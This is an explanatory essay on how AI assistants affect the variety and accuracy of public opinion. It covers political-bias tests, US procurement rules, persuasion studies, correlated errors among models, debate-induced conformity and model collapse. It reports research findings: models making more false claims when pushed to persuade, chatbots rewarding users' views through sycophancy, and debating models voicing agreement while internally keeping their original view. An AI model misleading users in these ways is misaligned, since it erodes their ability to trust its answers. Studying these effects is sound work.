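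Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes similar aims. Claude should stay factually accurate, avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. On request, it should make the best case for most viewpoints, in terms their supporters would recognise. This amounts to Overton pluralism by default and steerable pluralism on request. Anthropic puts these aims in the instructions Claude receives before each conversation and rewards matching traits in training. One such trait is presenting objective data "without suggesting that the human needs to change their mindset". This is reasonable for abortion, but it could make a model less likely to correct someone who believes that antibiotics cure colds.

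The two companies measure bias differently. OpenAI scores each answer against a standard, while Anthropic compares answers to opposing requests.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, which range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better, on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than GPT-4o and o3, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 and 0.138. Bias was low on neutral prompts and higher on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones.

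OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in a thousand responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. Another weakness is that an OpenAI model graded OpenAI models by OpenAI's own standard. The test also left out web search, so it couldn't detect a slanted choice of sources, and it concentrated on American English. OpenAI has since retired all four tested models from ChatGPT.

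Anthropic tested models with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, such as requests to argue for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and detailed, with equally strong evidence. It also recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often models refused.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
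|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

(Anthropic's post gives no figures for the cells with a dash.)

A model can score well on this test by giving equally one-sided answers to the two opposing prompts. About two-thirds of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers did not acknowledge an opposing view. Some prompts asked for persuasive essays, which are meant to be one-sided, but a user who sends only one of the two prompts never sees the other answer. To score well, a model must also give equally strong evidence for both sides. When the evidence favors one side, an honest model should fail, and a model that invents support for the weaker side could pass.

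Anthropic acknowledges that the test covered mainly US politics and only single replies, and that the models' settings differed. Claude, for example, had instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. When GPT-5 was the grader instead, its verdict on even-handedness was the same for 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar test. The largest disagreement was over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes it to GPT-5 sometimes counting answers as even-handed when they sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

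Both tests look for differences between left and right, so they can miss other slants. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide up welfare budgets for Spain and Germany. All four departed from the real budgets in a similar way. The study links this to public debate, which covers housing and youth unemployment much more than pensions and healthcare. It concludes that the bias comes from training data rather than later tuning. A shared pattern is weak evidence for that, because companies also tune their models in similar ways.

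Developers can also ask users whether a model seems biased. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw some popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt produced more neutral answers that more users trusted. But in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased, so a developer who relied only on users' perceptions could reward sycophancy.

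### US rules on "unbiased" AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Russell Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, tells agencies how to apply the order when they buy language models. The first principle, truth-seeking, requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

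New contracts must include both principles. Where practicable, agencies should also add them to existing contracts, and do so before extending those contracts. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and evaluation, guidance for users and a way to report biased output. An agency may ask for more, such as the model's standing instructions or the results of paired-prompt tests, but should avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as the model's weights, where practicable. It can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the rules there too. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

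By May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) had added the principles to its purchasing guidance. The memorandum does not require a specific test or set a passing score. Hickok (2026) criticises it in the legal publication Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

Even a vendor that sincerely follows neutrality rules must choose which positions its model should be neutral between. The midpoint between the two main American parties differs from the midpoint of German politics, and it moves when a party changes its platform, even if the evidence hasn't changed. A model that writes "estate tax" or "death tax" uses one side's vocabulary. Someone must also decide which questions are settled, and people may disagree about exactly that.

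The objection is sound, but it doesn't make all choices equally good. A developer can give equal help with opposing requests without finding a political midpoint, though it must judge which requests are comparable. If it publishes that judgement, other people can examine it. The federal rules partly allow for this, since they permit a slant that the user can readily see. A developer could go further and publish a list of the questions its assistant treats as settled, with reasons, so that critics could challenge particular entries.

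### What makes an assistant persuasive

How an assistant argues can also influence opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after discussing it with one of 19 models. The researchers told the model which side to argue for and compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

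Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Telling a model about the user added less than half a percentage point to its effect on average. Instructing it to use facts and evidence helped much more, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points.

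But the additional claims were less reliable. When the models were told to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies. This made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive but also lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

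The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The inaccurate claims probably appear because a model that has to produce many claims runs out of good ones. The most persuasive combination of conditions produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or about 6.6, were inaccurate, compared with about 0.9 inaccurate claims in an average conversation.

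Ordinary assistants are not instructed to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with them outside a paid study. Still, OpenAI's later training made the March 2025 version of GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. A developer could therefore change both persuasiveness and accuracy unintentionally in a routine update, so it makes sense to test for both before each release.

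### A preference for existing policies

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study in which Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo found that chatbots tend to favor existing policy, a bias that has little to do with political parties. The researchers wrote policy dilemmas in two versions that differed only in whether a measure was already in force. In one pair, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but when the pause was already policy, it advised against repealing it.

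The researchers used 24 scenarios, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and collected 28,800 responses from six chatbots. The chatbots supported a measure about 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% of the time when it was new. The reported odds of support were 7.5 times as high for existing measures. The two percentages give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the larger figure presumably comes from a statistical model that compares matched scenarios. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

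Some caution about change is sensible, because repealing a policy has downsides and an existing policy has at least been tried. But the dilemmas included no such reasons, and a swing from 34% to 70% is large. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the bias, so it may not extend to everyday choices.

If one country already pauses its turbines and another doesn't, a chatbot biased toward existing policy will tend to advise each to carry on. The two countries will keep their different policies without good advice about which is better. A developer can test for this bias by describing the same choice twice and changing only which option is already in place. Paired prompts from the left and right would not reveal it.

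### When people should end up agreeing

If an assistant gives well-supported answers, its users should come to agree more. That would reduce the variety of opinion, but only by removing mistakes, so it would be odd to regret the loss.

The strength of the evidence determines how much agreement is warranted. Suppose one user thinks a claim is 20% likely to be true and another thinks it is 80% likely. Evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false should raise their estimates to 83% and 99%, which narrows the gap from 60 points to about 15. Evidence that is only 1.5 times as likely should raise them to 27% and 86%, which leaves a gap of about 58 points. If an assistant narrows the gap to 15 points or less with the weaker evidence, something other than the evidence has changed at least one user's estimate.

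Hackenburg and colleagues' results show why agreement alone proves little. Their models changed people's minds in whichever direction the researchers had assigned, and were most persuasive when their claims were least accurate. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) describes a better case, in which people learned how much different actions reduce emissions. Only the group that used a chatbot built for personalised climate advice both gained knowledge and became more willing to act. However, the chatbot did not clearly improve understanding more than a web search did.

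On an open question, users should come to agree on the probabilities. If the evidence supports one theory at 60%, everyone can accept that figure while some researchers keep working on the other. On a question of values, evidence can lead people to agree only on the facts. Two officials may accept the same estimate of how many birds a pause would save and still vote differently. Evidence alone therefore probably doesn't explain why choices also converged on matters of taste and values in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

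A developer can check what is changing users' minds by running the same conversations with evidence that points the other way. If users then move towards the opposite answer, they are responding to the evidence, but if they still move towards the original one, the assistant is pushing them there.

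## Many users, few models: shared errors and feedback loops

People who use AI assistants may come to agree because they have all seen good evidence, or because they have all asked the same few models. A user who suspects an error can ask a second assistant, but if that assistant makes the same mistakes, its agreement is only weak evidence that the first answer was right. People also write about what they learn from models, and later models are trained on some of that text.

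### How much agreement is worth

Suppose n models each estimate a quantity, and each estimate has an error with variance v. If the errors are independent, the error of the average has variance v/n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance is

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

A panel of m independent models would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the correlated panel is worth:

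m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten votes with a pairwise correlation (r) of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent votes. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 1/r, which is 2.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the models had made errors at the same rates but independently, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

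When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since the annotators often disagreed with each other. But by a similar calculation, ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, so their errors overlapped less than the models' did.

Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that thirty estimates from different small models were worth 1.65 independent ones, while thirty from a single model were worth about 1.1.

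A majority vote among models can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the test questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

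The formula uses only the correlations between pairs, which don't determine how often every model fails at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and no two have correlated errors. If all three err independently, they are all wrong on one question in eight. With the same error rates and pairwise correlations, they are never all wrong if the number of wrong models on each question is always even, and they can all be wrong on one question in four if that number is always odd.

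Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, whereas the pairwise correlations between models predicted 2.3%. No vote among the models' answers can be right on such problems. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

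### How often models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison so far, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, against 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

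That last finding matters because people tend to choose the most accurate models. One possible reason for the finding is that the questions a good model still gets wrong often have a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key.

Other measurements of shared error are lower. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), pairs of models agreed on errors only 10 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Models of the same lineage agreed no more often than models of different lineages, and a voting method that allowed for shared errors was no more accurate than one that ignored them.

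There is only weak evidence that models from different companies make different mistakes, though buyers often assume they do. Chen's average error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the seven remaining models provided the equivalent of 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the original nine provided.

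Even a real drop in correlation may achieve little, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show for two models that check the same claims. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

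Gorbett and colleagues measured those average correlations within and across model families by reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% for pairs within a family to 8.9% for pairs across families. With another method of reading the verdicts, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate second model may therefore be a better choice than one from a different company.

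The way a model writes may predict which errors it shares with other models better than knowing who made it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, since answers with a similar structure compress well as a pair. After allowing for length and the mix of characters, models with less shared structure also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten groups of benchmark questions. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once structure was held fixed. Majority votes by groups of five models chosen for having little shared structure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than votes by other, equally capable groups.

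### Do models that debate correct one another?

Developers sometimes have models discuss a question before voting on the answer. In a multi-agent debate, each model answers alone, reads the others' answers and then answers again, often for several rounds.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small model. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single answer, 73.8% for the best form of debate, and 76.9% for a simple vote on the first answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

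They also explain why debate may add so little. Suppose each model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On average, 60% of the answers it reads will be right. If it shifts its belief in proportion to those answers, its belief in the right answer may rise or fall in any one debate, but the expected value stays at 60%. Debate raises accuracy only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones.

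Copies of the same model can influence one another's answers to some extent. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o and studied the questions on which the copies disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing any other answers, the copies changed 37% of their answers. When a copy had kept its answer in that test, it switched to another copy's answer 29.3% of the time after seeing the others' answers. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

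When at least one of the other copies was right, corrections were more likely than new errors, after adjusting for how many copies backed each answer. But the number of copies backing each answer also had a large effect. In a test with constructed answers from four peers, accuracy was 14% when one peer was right, 61% when two were, and 89% when three were.

For the group as a whole, the gains and losses cancelled out:

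| Method | Majority right | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote on five first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after each copy reconsiders alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after each copy sees the others' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after each copy also sees their reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

A full debate used 57% more tokens than private reconsideration and was no more accurate.

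Debate also hides disagreement among models. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether computer programs were correct. After one round of debate, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Before the debate, at least one model had dissented from two-thirds of the panel's wrong verdicts, but by the third round every wrong verdict was unanimous.

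Little of the rise in unanimity came from persuasion. Asking the models to reconsider, without showing them anything from the others, produced 79.6% of it. When Shu showed them random verdicts labelled as their peers', most changes followed the random majority. The round-by-round figures cover 291 of the original 600 programs, and the reconsideration-only and random-verdict tests cover a separate set of 280. The programs left out of the round-by-round figures tended to be harder cases, on which at least one model failed to give a usable verdict.

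A model that joins the majority may not have changed its internal assessment. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that had yielded and found that they still represented their original premise. The consensus a user sees can therefore overstate how much the models agree.

Better designs can reduce conformity. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) trained models to choose which peers to rely on. On one set of school mathematics problems, correct minorities adopted a wrong majority's answer 12.5% of the time, compared with 43.3% in ordinary debate. Accuracy rose only from 93.5 to 94.0% on that set, but from 76.3 to 85.0% on a harder one. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports gains over ordinary debate and voting on six benchmarks when models start with varied answers and state calibrated confidence, which gives a well-founded minority answer more weight.

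### When a community shares everything at once

Human communities face a similar choice between sharing results and keeping some independence. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between two methods without knowing which is better. Each scientist uses the method that looks better so far, then learns from her own results and those of connected colleagues. In the simulations, fully connected communities agreed sooner than sparsely connected ones but settled on the worse method more often.

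The reason is that nobody collects evidence about a method that everybody has abandoned. Suppose a new treatment cures 60% of patients and the old one is known to cure 50%. Four groups each try the new treatment on ten patients, and a group drops it if fewer than half recover. Each group has a 17% chance of dropping the better treatment. If the groups pool their 40 patients, the chance falls to about 7%, but then all four drop the treatment together and nobody finds out that it is better. If they decide separately, the chance that all four drop it is less than 0.1%, so at least one will almost certainly continue and can correct the others later.

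Independence has a drawback here, since there is a 52% chance that at least one group will give up the better treatment for a while. The diversity also has to be temporary. Zollman found that stubborn initial beliefs could protect a community as sparse connections do, but combining them could delay agreement for too long.

Critics question how general the result is. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that it holds mainly when the problem is hard because there are few scientists, the experiments are small and the methods are nearly equal in quality. In easier cases, full communication is about as reliable as limited communication and much faster. Frey and Šešelja (2020) changed several of Zollman's assumptions and found that the effect of connections depended heavily on context.

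If most researchers in a field get their summaries from one assistant, they in effect form a fully connected network. The critics' results suggest that this is harmless for questions that plentiful data will soon settle. But when a question is hard and the evidence is thin, the answer "the new treatment doesn't work" could end the research, whereas an answer that gives the treatment a 30% chance of working gives somebody a reason to run another trial.

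### The feedback loop, step by step

Zollman's scientists can always run new experiments. The feedback loop between people and models is riskier because it can also change the record from which both learn:

1. Developers train a model on text that people have written.
2. Later training makes the model favour its most common answers.
3. People read these answers and repeat them in articles, essays and posts.
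4. Developers collect the new text and train the next model on it.

Suppose 20% of the texts on a subject give a minority explanation and 80% give the usual one. If later training squares the odds in favor of the usual explanation, from 4:1 to 16:1, the model will give the minority explanation only 6% of the time. If half of the new texts then repeat the model's explanations and the other half keep the previous proportions, the minority explanation's share of new texts falls to 13%. Over three more rounds of training and writing, it falls to 8%, 4% and 2%.

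If half of the new texts come from people who examine the evidence for themselves, and 20% of those people still favour the minority explanation, its share levels off at about 11%. If the model gave the two explanations in the same proportions as its training text, the minority explanation's share would not decline on average.

The loop can also reduce the supply of independent text, because answers that people get in private chats don't become part of the public record. Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, cites a finding that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public, fell by 16% in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

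Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2025) models people who choose between paying full price to draw on the full range of what is known and paying less for an AI's answer, which leaves out rare knowledge. What they learn then forms the public's knowledge. In the main version, a 20% discount on AI content left public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as no discount did. People in the model can notice that rare knowledge has become valuable and pay for it, which slows its loss.

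Peterson's result follows from assuming that AI answers are narrower than the alternative. Consistent with this assumption, Wright and colleagues found that models offer less variety than web search, though they also found that the variety was growing in most model families. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) lists feedback loops among three main ways AI could damage public knowledge. It says that such loops already make people's output more alike but could also fragment it, which might happen if different groups came to rely on different models.

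### Training on model output

Even a model that doesn't favour common answers can lose rare ideas by chance. Suppose an idea appears in 1% of texts, and each new model learns from 100 texts written by the previous model. The chance that none of the 100 contains the idea is 37%, and if that happens, no later model can recover it. After ten rounds, the idea has about an 84% chance of having disappeared. If ten of the 100 texts in each round came from the original source instead, a lost idea would have about a 10% chance of returning in each round.

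Shumailov and colleagues showed a decline of this kind in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They repeatedly trained OPT-125m, a very small language model, on text generated by its previous version, and it became steadily worse at predicting real text. Keeping 10% of the original data in each round made the decline much smaller.

Later work disputed how far this applies to real systems. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that new text on the web doesn't replace the old. When the researchers kept the earlier data and added each round's output to it, the models' errors stayed within a limit. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) added that researchers use "model collapse" for several different things and that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic conditions.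 Developers now deliberately train some models, such as Olmo 3, on selected model output, so machine-written text doesn't by itself ruin a model. But these replies mostly concern general performance, and a model can perform well while rare ideas disappear from its answers.

### Whether a variety of models slows the decline

These experiments followed one model at a time, but real models learn from a web that contains text from many models. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested whether it is better to have one model or several. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After training, each copy wrote continuations of the passages it had received. The researchers mixed all the continuations, divided them equally among the copies and trained again, for ten rounds in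 all. After each round, they measured how well the copies predicted real Wikipedia text that was not in their training data.

A single model did best at first because it had all the data. But it deteriorated quickly and had the best average only over the first three rounds or fewer. Over all ten rounds, a group of four models had the best average for both model types tested, OPT-125m and GPT-2. The group of sixteen started worst, since each model had only a sixteenth of the text, but it improved over time. With a version of OPT almost three times as large, the group of sixteen did best over the ten rounds.

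Hodel and West's explanation for this is that a model learns little from text it wrote itself, but the same text may be new to a model that started with different passages. Replacing 10% of the machine text with original text in each round helped the single model most and narrowed the gap between the groups, but several models still did better than one in the long run.

The experiment shows that a ranking of models after one round of training can reverse after several. But the best number of models in it is weak evidence of how many AI companies the world needs. The models were tiny, and they differed only in which part of one dataset they had seen. In every round they also continued passages of real text, which tied their output to that text in a way the web doesn't. The score measures how well the models predict Wikipedia text, so it doesn't show whether rare claims or explanations survived.

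### Effects on people's writing and thinking

In the best-known experiment on people, Doshi and Hauser asked about 300 participants to write very short stories, some with story ideas from GPT-4 (*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, 2024). Readers rated stories by writers who could get up to five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by writers without help. The less creative writers gained most. Each writer had a reason to use the model, but the stories written with its ideas were more like one another.

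In the opinion article *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue that language models are making people's language, perspectives and reasoning more alike. When language models polished posts, news articles, abstracts and essays, the texts became more similar in complexity, and it became harder to predict the writer's politics, personality, gender or age from them. That protects privacy, but it could also hide the changes in language that are an early sign of Alzheimer's disease. In another study, people who wrote with a model that favoured or opposed social media tended to move towards that view.

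The evidence for standardisation is stronger for writing than for thought. A person can accept a model's phrasing while keeping her own reasons. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tracked people's reasoning over years of using these models. They also accept that some standardisation helps people understand and work with one another.

AI suggestions sometimes increase diversity. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze and colleagues asked more than 800 people to suggest new uses for everyday objects after seeing earlier suggestions. When many of those suggestions came from ChatGPT, the group's own ideas became more varied, though individual ideas were no more creative. These participants saw suggestions from both people and ChatGPT, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers got ideas only from the model. A model may add variety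 when people also have other sources of ideas, and reduce it when it supplies everyone's starting point.

Ghafouri argues on theoretical grounds that uniformity within fields could increase variety between them. If a model explains biology and economics in the same plain style, an economist can more easily borrow an idea from biology. This depends on people questioning and combining the model's answers, and Ghafouri expects many to simply accept them.

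Sourati and colleagues report that AI help harms creativity most when people use it early, while they are still looking for ideas. A writing assistant could therefore ask for a rough outline before it offers suggestions. But people who want help because they can't think of anything would then have to wait for it.

### What builders and buyers can change

A builder who uses several models should record each model's answer before it sees the others', and check doubtful cases then. Even without debate, five answers cost five times as much as one, and for GPT-4o the vote gained only about one percentage point. The disagreements are more useful than the vote, but checking them takes work. In Kohli's study, at least one model dissented on 681 of 1,000 items. A person who checked all 681 would have found about 250 of the panel's 280 errors and missed the 30 or so on which every model agreed.

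**Several providers.** A second provider adds a contract, a price and a system to secure. A vote among models may also be less accurate than the best model alone. In principle, a program could send each question to a model that will answer it correctly. In Chen's test with 15 models, perfect choices would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%, but the programs tested achieved almost none of this gain. One program, a language model, sent every question to the model that was best overall.

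Before paying for a second provider, a buyer can compare the models' errors on a sample of her own questions. If she has no answer key, she can use a method from Gorbett and colleagues and ask each model separately about contradictory claims, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The method misses cases where both models consistently choose the wrong claim, so it gives only a minimum number of shared errors.

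If a user consults a panel of models, several versions of one model can outvote all the others, even though together they are worth little more than one vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes holding a vote within each family of models and then giving each family one vote. This helps when one family is much larger than the others and its members share more errors with each other than with models outside it, provided that each family is usually right.

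Besides improving accuracy, using different models can give a good applicant whom one model wrongly rejects a chance with another employer. That chance is lost if the models share the mistake. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even when each employer picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked applicants independently at random. Some applicants may have suited none of the jobs, so accurate screening could also have left more than 0.3% without an interview.

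**Training models on different data** may add more diversity than a choice between companies that have all trained on the same web. A model could specialise in a field, a language or a community's own records. In Hodel and West's experiment, such models performed worse in the early rounds because each had less data. A company competing on this year's benchmarks has little reason to accept that, so Hodel and West suggest public subsidies for models that use less common data and serve minority communities. Taxpayers would then pay for models that may be weaker at general tasks.

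**Limits on machine-written text.** A developer can keep an archive of text from before chatbots, pay people for new writing, and limit the share of machine-written text in training. But the archive becomes outdated, and new writing is expensive. Detection programs miss many machine-written articles, and a stricter program would discard more human work. A strict limit also removes accurate and useful machine-written text. Whether a text adds anything the model hasn't already learned matters more than its origin, so a developer could prioritize text that reports new observations, such as measurements, interviews and court records, even if a model helped write it.
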